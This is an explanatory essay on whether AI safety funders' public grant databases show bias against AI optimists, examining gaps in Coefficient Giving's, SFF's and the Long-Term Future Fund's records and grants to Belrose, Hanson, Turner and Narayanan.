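# What public grant databases can and cannot reveal about funder bias against AI optimists

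## The accusation, the funders and three meanings of bias

The largest private funders of AI safety use the term to mean research and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, whether because systems escape human control or because people use them to make weapons or seize power. Philanthropies pay for much of this work, and several publish a grant database, a public list that usually gives the recipient, amount, date and purpose of each grant. Critics say that these funders favour people who expect disaster, while defenders say that the funders pay plenty of people who disagree with them. Both sides cite the databases, so readers often open one to find out whether AI safety money avoids people who doubt AI doom.

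Nobody can tell from a list of grants whether funders avoid doubters without first defining who counts as a doubter and what counts as avoidance. It also helps to know whose money it is.

### The funders

The argument mostly concerns four safety-aligned funders, meaning donors or grantmakers whose stated aims include reducing catastrophic risk from AI. By far the largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving in this area at $409 million across 232 grants.

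The other three are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), started in 2019, distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money and recommended about $35 million in 88 grants in 2025. Manifund, which publishes the bulletin, is a platform where applicants post proposals publicly and individual "regrantors" independently decide what to fund; it distributed about $6 million. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and used to give five or six million dollars a year, but gave only $1.2 million in 2025. Its parent, EA Funds, closed it in August 2026 and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund.

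Manifund describes many of its figures as best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row, but the proportions are clear enough. Coefficient accounts for roughly 70% of the bulletin's 2025 total, which includes about $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors. A claim about what "AI safety money" does is therefore mostly a claim about Coefficient. The smaller funders are not fully independent of it either. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to SFF's main round in 2026 and is paying for $29 million of the $63 million it recommended.

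### Who the optimists are

In late 2023 two machine-learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, launched the AI Optimists website with an essay titled "AI is easy to control". Both have received money from safety-aligned funders. The essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering" but not the main danger in the world. That estimate excludes harm from deliberate misuse of AI.

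Belrose and Pope start by comparing AI training to raising children. Parents cannot see or edit what goes on in a child's brain. They rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most people still turn out reasonably decent. The developers of a neural network can see and control far more. They can read every weight (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and every activation (the signals that pass through the network as it runs). They can also change the weights directly by gradient descent, which shifts each weight a little in whatever direction improves performance. Belrose and Pope reason that if crude outside pressure works tolerably on humans, this more precise control should work better on AI.

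Belrose and Pope add that a secret plot would not survive training, because gradient descent tends to repurpose circuitry used for planning a murder to improve the network's performance on its task. Testers can also reset an AI's memory and run the same experiment on it thousands of times, which no psychologist can do with a person. Because each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next, Belrose and Pope expect people to keep control even of systems well beyond human ability.

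Pope had already attacked one of the other side's standard arguments. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that leaves its safety training behind, and they cite the rapid rise of humans as a precedent. *The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of Pope, quotes Pope's reply that human evolution "is not an allegory or a warning" but a series of events with specific mechanical causes, and that the precedent is worth nothing unless those causes also operate in AI research.

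Byrnes (2023), a pessimist, wrote one of the more careful responses, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, which makes two main objections. The first is that even if the technical problem turns out to be easy, someone motivated by ambition, curiosity or the belief that it is wrong to make servile machines will still build an AI that badly wants some outcome. The world will then contain power-seeking systems alongside obedient ones. The second is that Pope and Belrose's essay draws its evidence from today's large language models. An AI that kept learning as it worked, as a brain does, would change with every experiment, so repeatable tests would be less of an advantage. Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models and says that it holds wherever developers can optimise a network's internals directly.

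Byrnes thought 1% was too low for anyone who had considered the matter carefully, but welcomed the essay as substantive and called its reasons interesting and well considered. This matters more to the question of bias than who is right, because a funder that rejected good work because its author held such views could not justify doing so by claiming that serious people in the field dismiss them out of hand.

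An AI optimist is someone who works on or writes about AI and thinks AI-caused human extinction or takeover is very unlikely. People often mislabel two other groups as AI optimists.

Expecting slow AI progress is a view about timing, and it doesn't imply optimism about outcomes. Someone can believe that dangerous AI is sixty years off and that it will probably end badly. Open Philanthropy, one of the funders, took a position in 2016 that an optimist could have shared. It saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI would arrive within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it thought the most likely outcomes were good.

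Critics concerned with present harms dispute which AI risks should come first. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is typical of the more measured criticism. The group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the sole focus, and complains that talk of superintelligence draws attention from models that need governing now. Someone can hold that position without thinking extinction risk is low, so a grant list with no present-harms groups on it is very weak evidence of how the funder treats people like Belrose. The wider term "doubter" is used below for anyone who rejects a main premise of the case for catastrophic risk: that dangerous AI is coming soon, that it will be hard to control, or that preventing catastrophe should come first.

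### The charge of monoculture

Much of the academic criticism comes from people concerned with present harms, who often describe the field as a monoculture. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the field's prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions". Their phrase "near-monoculture" has remained in use. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff partly attribute that reputation to the rationalists, a subculture that formed around the blog LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, with its own norms of argument and a taste for quantification. They also cite the sector's close relationship with its major donors as one reason for its rise.

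The fullest version of the charge comes from a group at Princeton University that began in 2022 by asking what the field's money was buying. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, reports that they found it paid for web forums and career advice that lead young people into the field, forecasting of AI progress, research on emergent capabilities and on aligning AI with human values, and prize competitions worth up to $1 million. More and more newcomers have no attachment to the founding ideas, but they have to pass through institutions that the founders' culture shaped. Ahmed asks whether those ideas could become an "epistemic monoculture, crowding out other points of view". *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic paper from the same project, argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one, which sustains itself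 through recruitment and its own ways of producing knowledge.

Little of this is an accusation against any grantmaker. According to Ahmed, the narrowing happens in forums, careers advice and institutions, and it could produce a very uniform list of grantees even if no programme officer ever marked anyone down for an opinion.

Popular versions of the accusation are blunter. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a world that regulates drones the way it regulates AI, where nearly all the money goes to new graduates and "oddball drone bloggers" who ponder whether superintelligent dogs will fly drones into people, a possibility "which they all believe is high". This is satire, but because it says "all", a few names on a grant list could refute it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes and rebuts a political version, in which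 funding records show that worry about AI is a paid influence campaign. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the message of AI risk and deserve scepticism like any other powerful interest, but replies that industry insiders and political groups with motives of their own are spreading the accusation. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether the safety funders discriminate.

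Some critics of the funders don't think they are too gloomy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complains that Open Philanthropy's estimates of the danger were badly founded and controlled the funding.

The largest funder gives a short answer in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, which appeared under the Open Philanthropy name. In it, Berger and Oehlsen say that in its early years the organisation funded many grantees who disagreed about the nature of the risks and how to reduce them, and that it regarded this as "a feature of our approach, not a bug". Their current principles include supporting experts "who disagree with us and each other". As evidence, they cite two papers on biological weapons from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, and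 the other found that the models of the day did not add much to the danger of an attack. They also mention an essay contest in which the top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's thinking.

This answer is only partial, because it comes from the accused, who picked the examples. The examples also show disagreement over the nature of a risk, or over what a particular generation of chatbots can do for a would-be terrorist, rather than over whether the risk is worth worrying about at all. A funder could welcome the first kinds of disagreement and still dismiss Belrose. But if the answer is accurate, it does show that the funder doesn't pay only for agreement.

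Berger and Oehlsen also say plainly that the money is for "the highest-stakes risks", such as catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that they often find proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms too restrictive. A group working on present harms that reads this will conclude, probably correctly, that it should seek funding elsewhere. Whether that is bias depends on what the word means.

### Three histories of one list

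Suppose a funder lists 40 grants for a year, and only one went to an AI optimist. At least three different histories could explain that result.

In one of them, ten optimists applied with sound plans to test whether AI models conceal their goals, which is work the funder routinely supports. The staff read the applicants' blog posts, disliked them, and rejected nine of the ten in favour of pessimists whose plans were no better. This is viewpoint bias, which means treating an applicant worse because of their opinion about AI risk when the proposed work is equally good and within the funder's scope. Rejecting an optimist's proposal because it is weak or out of scope is not viewpoint bias. Viewpoint bias is the most serious of the charges because it would violate the principle that Berger and Oehlsen profess.

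Funders do sometimes judge the person as well as the project. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew an announced grant recommendation, citing public statements by the recipient that it found "contrary to the values of SFF". Manifund does not connect those statements with views on AI risk, so this is not a case of viewpoint bias. But the recipient's name no longer appears on SFF's list for the year, so the list now shows no trace of the decision.

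Suppose ten optimists apply again, but this time nine of them want to study discrimination in hiring software or to speed up drug discovery. The staff reject all nine, as they would have rejected a pessimist with the same plans. They are applying a scope rule, a funder's stated limit on what work it will pay for, whoever proposes it. Coefficient has a very explicit one in Project Tailwind, its September 2026 call for founders of new safety organisations, which automatically screens out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

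A scope rule can affect some groups more than others without mentioning anyone's opinions. Someone who puts the danger at 1% has less reason to spend a career on it than someone who puts it at 30%, so a rule that admits only work on the danger will admit fewer optimists. When the work is advocacy, a limit on the work is very nearly a limit on the people who would want to do it. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser called the boundaries fuzzy and said that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. A proposal to show that AI risk is overblown would raise the same difficulty. A funder might reject it on the grounds that it does nothing to reduce risk,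 or might want it badly because hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake if the author is right.

In the remaining history, only one optimist applied and got the grant, so the funder had no other optimists to reject for their opinions or subject. There is some reason to think doubters might stay away. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". People who feel that way seem unlikely to apply for AI safety grants, though neither Krueger nor Saphra was talking about grants, and Saphra also says that safety has since become very popular in computer science departments. Coefficient finds most of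 its grantees through its own research, so the equivalent there would be an optimist its staff never came across.

These histories can also combine. If the staff reject two optimists for their opinions, seven others may hear about it and decide not to apply. The funder could then truthfully say that it had rejected hardly any optimists that year, even though only one of its 40 published grants went to an optimist.

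## What the databases record and what they omit

A list of grants can help test the accusation of bias only if it includes most of the grants and enough detail to work out who received each one and for what. The lists people cite in this debate are fairly complete, but their detail about each grant is weaker. They also omit nearly all rejected applications.

### Coefficient's lists

Coefficient keeps a separate list of grants for each of its funds. Most of its AI grants are listed under the Navigating Transformative AI fund, and some are under GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities. Entries in Open Philanthropy's old AI list included only a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. For example, the entry titled "SeedAI — General Support" lists a grant of $1,610,178 but doesn't include what SeedAI does or what its staff think about extinction.

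Even these few fields have gaps and inconsistencies. The amount was blank for a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity. Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which covers much of the same money, lists it as $1.65 million. Two grants to ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, have the same title but different labels. One list has a grant of $140,382 under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and the other has a grant of $954,911 under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Filtering for the AI label alone would miss the larger grant.

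Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that its databases feature the "vast majority" of the grants each fund has made. In rare cases, Coefficient Giving leaves out a grant because publishing it could endanger the grantee, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective. It usually adds entries within a few months, though it sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. Some entries combine several similar grants, and others describe contracts, such as those to produce research that anyone can read. Coefficient Giving's privacy policy tells applicants only that "many grants" appear in the databases, and neither document gives a percentage.

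Open Philanthropy's earlier version of the policy was more specific about the exceptions. Some grantees lived in countries whose governments had a history of targeting people who ran charitable projects. Others worked on contentious political issues, where details of their work could have helped their opponents prepare. Some asked for privacy.

The lists have become less informative over time. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth account of each grant, in which it tried to set out its hopes and reservations. After that, it wrote in depth about only some grants, and most got a page with a brief summary. In mid-2025 it stopped producing these summary pages as well.

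The summaries were short, but grantees' opinions are harder to work out without them. According to one, a grant to the University of Michigan was for Professor Samet Oymak's work on AI control and on supervising AI systems. From the university's name alone, a researcher couldn't tell whose opinions to look up. Another summary described a grant to the Center for AI Safety as an "exit grant", which gave the group about a year of support as Open Philanthropy stopped funding it. Without the summary, the grant would look like a sign that Open Philanthropy had confidence in the group.

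Many grants are too recent to have a summary. The Navigating Transformative AI fund had made more than 480 grants in total, according to a copy of its page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and Manifund counts 189 for 2025 alone.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual grantees and removed some names from older pages. Its 2025 list still had an entry for "Daniel Kang — Research on AI Benchmarks", but other entries cover groups. One records $113,372 for an unstated number of people "pursuing work and study" related to AI risk, and another records $1.84 million for the entire 2022 class of the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship. Readers can't tell from either entry whether any of the recipients were AI optimists.

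### How much of Coefficient's money is missing

Manifund found 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025 in the Navigating Transformative AI list. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). Manifund cites the difference of about $27 million as evidence that the database understates Coefficient's AI giving.

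That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the two figures cover different things. The funder doesn't mention policy work in describing the $351 million, but the Navigating Transformative AI list includes it, so the real gap could be larger than $27 million. The gap could also be zero, because some of the fieldbuilding money is probably in the GCR Opportunities list, which had another $85.0 million for 2025. Good Ventures, for example, files a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, under global catastrophic risks rather than AI. The two lists total $409 million, well above what the funder says it committed, so they may include nearly all of the 2025 money.

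The gap for 2026 is much harder to explain. Manifund's November bulletin found 75 grants worth $240.6 million in the Navigating Transformative AI list for the year so far, and 13 worth $46.3 million in the other list. The total, about $287 million, is less than the $352 million Coefficient says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone.

Three grants make up much of the shortfall. Manifund could not find any of them in the database, although Coefficient's own post describes all three. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, will get more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million is for an institute where the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman hopes to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Together,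 the three grants total as much as the entire Navigating Transformative AI list for the year.

A backlog is the most likely explanation, since Coefficient has been approving grants much faster than before. Secrecy can't be the reason, because Pirate Wires (2026) reported Resolution's announcement of its grant in the week of 10 July, nearly four months before the bulletin.

When the Resolution grant appears, an entry of $160 million would include money that Coefficient might never pay. Resolution says that $108 million is a base amount and that the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

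The totals for a year also change after it ends. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, Manifund saw the 2025 figure for GCR Opportunities fall from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund infers that Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies grants as well as adding them. Two correct counts of the same year, made a month apart, may therefore differ, so anyone publishing a count should keep a dated copy of the list.

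American tax filings offer a partial check. OpenGrants' *What has this foundation actually funded?* (2026) lists the recipient, amount, purpose and year of each grant that US foundations and grantmaking charities report to the tax authorities. But Coefficient Giving usually doesn't pay its grantees directly. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, it recommends a grant, and then its own grantmaking entity or a partner such as Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust makes the payment. A search of the filings for Coefficient's name would therefore miss much of its giving. Its recommendations are a good guide to what gets funded, since more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves have gone on to receive funding.

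### The smaller funders

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants appear in EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which has 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 and also covers animal welfare, global health and effective altruism infrastructure. Users can filter it by fund, date, grantee and size, or download all of it. When the database launched in October 2022, its entries gave the fund, the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project, according to *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022).

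The fund's managers also used to publish reports explaining some of their decisions at length, and these are more useful for judging bias than anything in the lists. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes Oliver Habryka's reasons for giving the alignment researcher Alexander Turner $220,000. Habryka disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's research, but thought that Turner had done it well and had shown Habryka to be at least partly wrong. He rated the fund's grants to Turner among its best in recent years. This is direct evidence of a grantmaker paying for work despite doubting its premises, though it isn't a case of funding an AI optimist. The database entry alone would show only that Turner received money. The last such report covers grants up to March 2024.

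Grantees can also keep themselves out of the public record. EA Funds made public reports optional after several people said they weren't applying because they didn't want one. It told individuals that opting out would very rarely affect their chances. If the fund is uncomfortable making a grant privately, it may pass the application to private donors, and a grant they make doesn't appear in the fund's accounts. Some readers objected that donors could no longer see where their money went. One suggested publishing the type of grant without the name, which EA Funds said it would consider.

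Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund paid 327 grantees, of whom 52 (16%) asked for no public report. Those 52 received $1.41 million, about 12% of the money the fund paid out, so the typical unreported grant was probably small.

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) records that 13 grantees opted out of public reports over the next eleven months and another 25 asked for anonymous ones. If all 38 are among the 141 grantees the fund paid in that period, its reports don't name more than a quarter of them.

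Recent grants are slow to appear in the database. At the start of November 2026, it listed 13 Long-Term Future Fund grants for the year, worth $0.69 million, while EA Funds' own payout chart showed 18, worth $1.52 million. Seven of the 13 had appeared only in the previous two weeks. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had no grants in the database yet.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its list round by round. Each entry in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the donor, the organisation or person, the charity that will receive the money, the purpose and the amount. The purpose is nearly always "general support", which reveals little. But SFF also breaks the amount down by the panels of evaluators who recommended it, and no other large funder in this group does this. The breakdown shows that evaluators working for the same donor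 can disagree greatly about one applicant. The main panel recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, while a panel focused on freedom recommended $1,561,000.

The list contains recommendations, and SFF warns that some may change or never become grants. It later removed one from its 2026 list. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million for 2025 is in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if other donors contribute. Such pledges make up most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's award. Many recipients also have a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts money for a project without its own charitable status. For example, Lightcone Infrastructure receives the $230,000 for David Lorell's research, so someone who sorts the list by receiving charity will credit that money to Lightcone.

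Several other funders make far less public, according to Manifund:

| Funder | Money | Public at the start of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | About $60 million for AI safety in 2025 | For one of its funds, the number of organisations supported in nine months (18) |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million in AI resilience grants under preparation in June 2026 | No list of grantees |
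| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million in 2025, an estimate | 17 grants worth $1.75 million on its Manifund account |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million expected from its first round | No results, though one recipient has announced its grant |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million planned for 2026 | Some grantees' names, but no totals |

For now, nobody, whether critic or defender, can use public grant lists to say much about how these funders treat doubters.

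### Money that passes through intermediaries

Much of the money goes first to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. This practice, called regranting, causes two problems for anyone working from lists of grants.

Adding funders' grant lists together can count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so a good part of that money appears in both funders' lists. Other donors to the fund had lists of their own. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) records $675,000 that Jaan Tallinn gave the fund through SFF.

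Funders sometimes list other funders' grants. In its list for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund put its own totals beside those of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme for which Tallinn was also the largest donor. Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers set up the newer ARM Fund, whose *Grants* page includes, under "past grants", awards the team recommended at their old fund. One is $200,000 for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge. Someone who combined the two funds' lists without checking for duplicates would count that grant twice and treat it as two funders' independent judgement of Krueger.

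The databases can also omit the final recipient. Good Ventures' list shows the $25.6 million for BlueDot as a single entry, but BlueDot has since made 1,276 grants to more than a thousand recipients. These grants total $9.15 million, average about $7,000 each, and were nearly all made in 2026. Because BlueDot has raised $71 million in total from various donors, nobody can tell which of them Good Ventures' money paid for. In September 2026 Coefficient also transferred its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot, so grants to individuals that might once have appeared in Coefficient's list, at least as a grouped entry, will now be BlueDot's. Resolution also has a small budget for regranting.

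When assessing bias, who chose the grantee matters more than who supplied the money. If the Long-Term Future Fund gave money to an AI optimist in 2022, its managers deserve the credit, even though nearly half of the money came from Open Philanthropy. If they turned an optimist down for bad reasons, they were at fault. Open Philanthropy was responsible for choosing to fund them and continuing to do so.

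### Whether the gaps depend on opinion

Gaps in a database distort the comparison between optimists and other grantees only if people with one opinion are more likely to be missing than people with another. If a sixth of the optimists and a sixth of everyone else are missing, the optimists' share of the remaining grantees stays about the same.

Opt-outs could substantially change an estimate of how many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees are AI optimists. In 2022–23, 52 of its 327 grantees opted out. Suppose a researcher looked up the other 275 and found ten optimists, or 3.6%. The true share would be 3.1% (10 of 327) if none of the hidden grantees were optimists and 19% (62 of 327) if all of them were. The upper figure is very implausible, but if half of the fund's optimists had opted out, there would have been 20 in all, or 6.1% of grantees.

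Most of the reasons people give for opting out have nothing to do with AI. EA Funds mentions people who worry about their job prospects and people who need money for mental health support. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, suspected that some grantees wanted anonymity just because having their funding sources made public "can be annoying".

But an optimist has an extra reason to keep quiet, because taking money from a fund associated with fear of extinction could be embarrassing among colleagues who think the fear is silly. There is some evidence that the association did harm. In a note on a 2022 grant for work on prediction-market regulation, Zhang guessed that connections to effective altruism had gone from "a mild plus" to "a moderate liability" within a year. The grantee disagreed and thought the connections still helped.

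Coefficient's exceptions may well have the opposite effect, making its published list look more balanced than its actual giving. It is most likely to withhold a grant when publicity would help the grantee's political opponents. Critics already use funding records to portray concern about AI as a paid campaign, so people who lobby for tighter rules on AI have good reason to want their grants kept private, and most of them presumably take AI's risks seriously. Nobody outside Coefficient knows how many such grants there are, although "rare cases" suggests not many.

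Of these gaps, only delay has a reasonably clear direction. The big grants missing from the 2026 list went to organisations that exist because their founders or funders think AI could be dangerous. Suppose doubters had received $5 million of the $240.6 million in that list, or 2.1%. Adding the $240 million for Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute would cut the doubters' share to about 1%. The same three grants would barely affect a count, raising the number of entries only from 75 to 78. Counting grants is therefore safer than adding up dollars when comparing optimists with everyone else, as long as the researcher remembers that one entry may represent a whole class of students.

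## Doubters who appear in the grant lists

Even with these gaps, the lists include some well-known doubters. One is Nora Belrose, who launched the AI Optimists website with Quintin Pope. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, to support Belrose's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. That is about $660,000 a year, and Belrose could use it to hire other researchers.

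### What Belrose had said by November 2023

The staff had very likely decided on this $2.6 million grant before they could read the recipient's estimate of a 1% risk of extinction. The estimate probably became public at about the time of the award, since Byrnes called the essay containing it new when he posted *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* on 1 December 2023.

They could have read an earlier essay, though, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which Belrose published on 16 September 2023 as part of the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI pause debate*. It drew 167 comments on a forum where Open Philanthropy staff post. Belrose argued that alignment research was going well, that developers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", and that theoretical safety work before 2020 had achieved very little and might have done harm. The essay also contained an early version of the comparison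 between training an AI and raising a child.

In the September essay, Belrose gave no probability of extinction but took catastrophe seriously. Belrose thought almost all the danger of misaligned AI came from a "fast takeoff", in which AI abilities jump so suddenly that nobody has time to correct mistakes. Belrose argued that a pause on AI research would make such a jump more likely because chips would keep improving in the meantime. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same price after a ten-year pause, and use it all at once. Belrose also feared that a world government strong enough to enforce a pause might become a permanent tyranny.

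Open Philanthropy funded Belrose, who was already a prominent optimist about alignment but had not yet published an estimate of 1%. Its grant summary mentions only the research, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff discussed Belrose's opinions or even knew about them.

### Three years for a sceptic's scenario

The grant to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was much smaller, but it is better evidence because the funder recorded what it disagreed with. In April 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, and his colleague Alexander Berger interviewed Hanson as part of their investigation of AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) mostly covers why Hanson doubted a "hard takeoff", in which a single AI improves within days or weeks until it can overpower everyone else.

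Open Philanthropy saw some chance that a few more advances as significant as deep learning would be enough to match human intelligence. Hanson thought this very unlikely because he believed the brain consists of many modules, so improving any one helps only a little. He compared intelligence to an economy, where a company with a brilliant invention may dominate its own industry but not all the others. Google's software, for example, gave it a big advantage over its rivals but only a tiny one over the rest of the world. He thought an AI would also have to trade with people and other AIs for whatever it couldn't do itself, which would give them time to copy its advances.

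Two months later the funder recommended $264,525 over three years for Hanson to study a scenario built on these assumptions. It added $12,910 in 2017 to cover the rising cost of releasing Hanson from teaching, which brings the figure in the database to $277,435. In the scenario, AI reaches human level through the steady accumulation of ordinary software, and no single company or government controls it. Hanson would work out what happens to society during and after the change, and ideally write a book about it.

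Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* states that the funder did not think Hanson's scenario was necessarily the most likely way for AI to develop. The funder's main worry was that it might later decide the scenario had been foreseeably very unlikely. It recommended the grant anyway because it wanted more scenarios analysed, considered Hanson "a particularly original thinker", and believed he would move on to other research without the money. Hanson wrote in *AI As Software Grant* that nobody had supported his futurist work before, including during the years he spent on a book about emulated brains.

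This grant comes close to funding an argument against the funder's premises, but it paid Hanson to explore the consequences of a sceptical assumption, not to defend it. The funder also saw his particular interest in scenarios where AI transforms the world as a point in his favour. It might have been less receptive to an economist who expected AI to have only a modest effect.

The grant doesn't seem to have softened Hanson's views. In September 2019, shortly after the three-year grant was due to end, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that it was too early to put much effort into the risks. He compared building up a field of AI safety so far in advance to asking people in the year 1000 to build up a field to study nuclear war. He also complained that people worried about AI don't engage enough with their critics.

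### Disagreement over how to do the research

The $220,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund approved for Alexander Turner in April 2023 is a weaker example than it first appears. The grant was for a year of his research on reinforcement learning, which trains an AI through rewards, and on "shard theory", an account of how such training shapes an AI's values. The fund had already given him three grants of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022, and in March 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team he led.

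Oliver Habryka backed the grant despite his doubts about Turner's research direction. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he explains that he wanted to encourage work that proved him partly wrong even more than work whose effects he was sure of. A grantmaker who follows that principle should benefit doubters. But Habryka's disagreement was about which research would help, and nothing in his note suggests that Turner thought the danger was small. The fund's first grant to Turner was for studying when and why AI systems would seek power over their environment, which is one of the pessimists' central worries.

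Habryka says he often disagrees with the alignment researchers whose applications he evaluates. Another manager, Thomas Larsen, recommended $167,480 for four people trying to detect dishonesty in AI systems, although he doubted their approach would contribute much to a full solution. These grants show that the fund tolerated disagreement among people who want to make AI safe. They reveal much less about how it would treat someone who thinks AI is already fairly safe.

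Two other grants in the same report look more like support for dissent. One was $7,645 to research the assumptions behind most existing work on AI alignment and forecasting. The other was $75,346 for independent writing on the sociology and philosophy of "longtermist" effective altruism, the branch of the movement most concerned with the far future. Either grant could have produced a critique or a defence, and readers can't look up which because both recipients are anonymous.

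### A later case, and some refusals

The clearest case since 2023 is Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for his project to build a benchmark of how well AI systems can do AI research and development. The money came through an open request for proposals to test AI agents on realistic tasks.

Narayanan is a sharp critic of the people the funder usually supports. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. They argue that these estimates are guesses, because there are no similar past events to count and no theory from which to calculate the answer.

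Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't use forecasters' track records to decide whose guesses to trust either. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart, so someone who hugely exaggerates rare dangers could have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the AI safety community "a bit insular" and suggest that declaring a high chance of doom is a way its members show their commitment.

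Narayanan's group still used money from Coefficient Giving. The group's website, Princeton University's *SAgE*, lists Coefficient among its funders, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) acknowledges its support. Those acknowledgements may refer to the original grant, so they don't prove that Coefficient renewed it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of the risk are too high, but they don't say that the risk is very low.

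Refusals are harder to find, and the few that people have talked about don't involve optimism. A Long-Term Future Fund manager has said that the fund once turned down EleutherAI because its work seemed mostly to make AI more capable, but told EleutherAI it would be interested in alignment research by some of the same people. The fund was applying a rule about what kind of work it supports, and Open Philanthropy later funded EleutherAI to do roughly that kind of safety research.

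Habryka has also guessed that Hanson could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. But he said the same of Yudkowsky, who is deeply pessimistic about AI, and he blamed the funder's concern for its reputation. If Habryka is right, the funder has become wary of controversial people regardless of their views on AI.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy invited essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Berger and Oehlsen cite this contest as evidence of the funder's openness. It attracted 135 submissions, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). The six winning essays shared $225,000, and all of them gave reasons to expect dangerous AI later or to worry about it less.

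Two essays won first prizes of $50,000. In one, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Investors would see less need to save if they thought AI was about to make everyone rich, and no point in saving if they thought it was about to kill everyone. Either belief would push up long-term interest rates, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract money, and rates were too low for investors to believe either. The argument is about when transformative AI will arrive, and it would apply equally whether that AI was beneficial or deadly.

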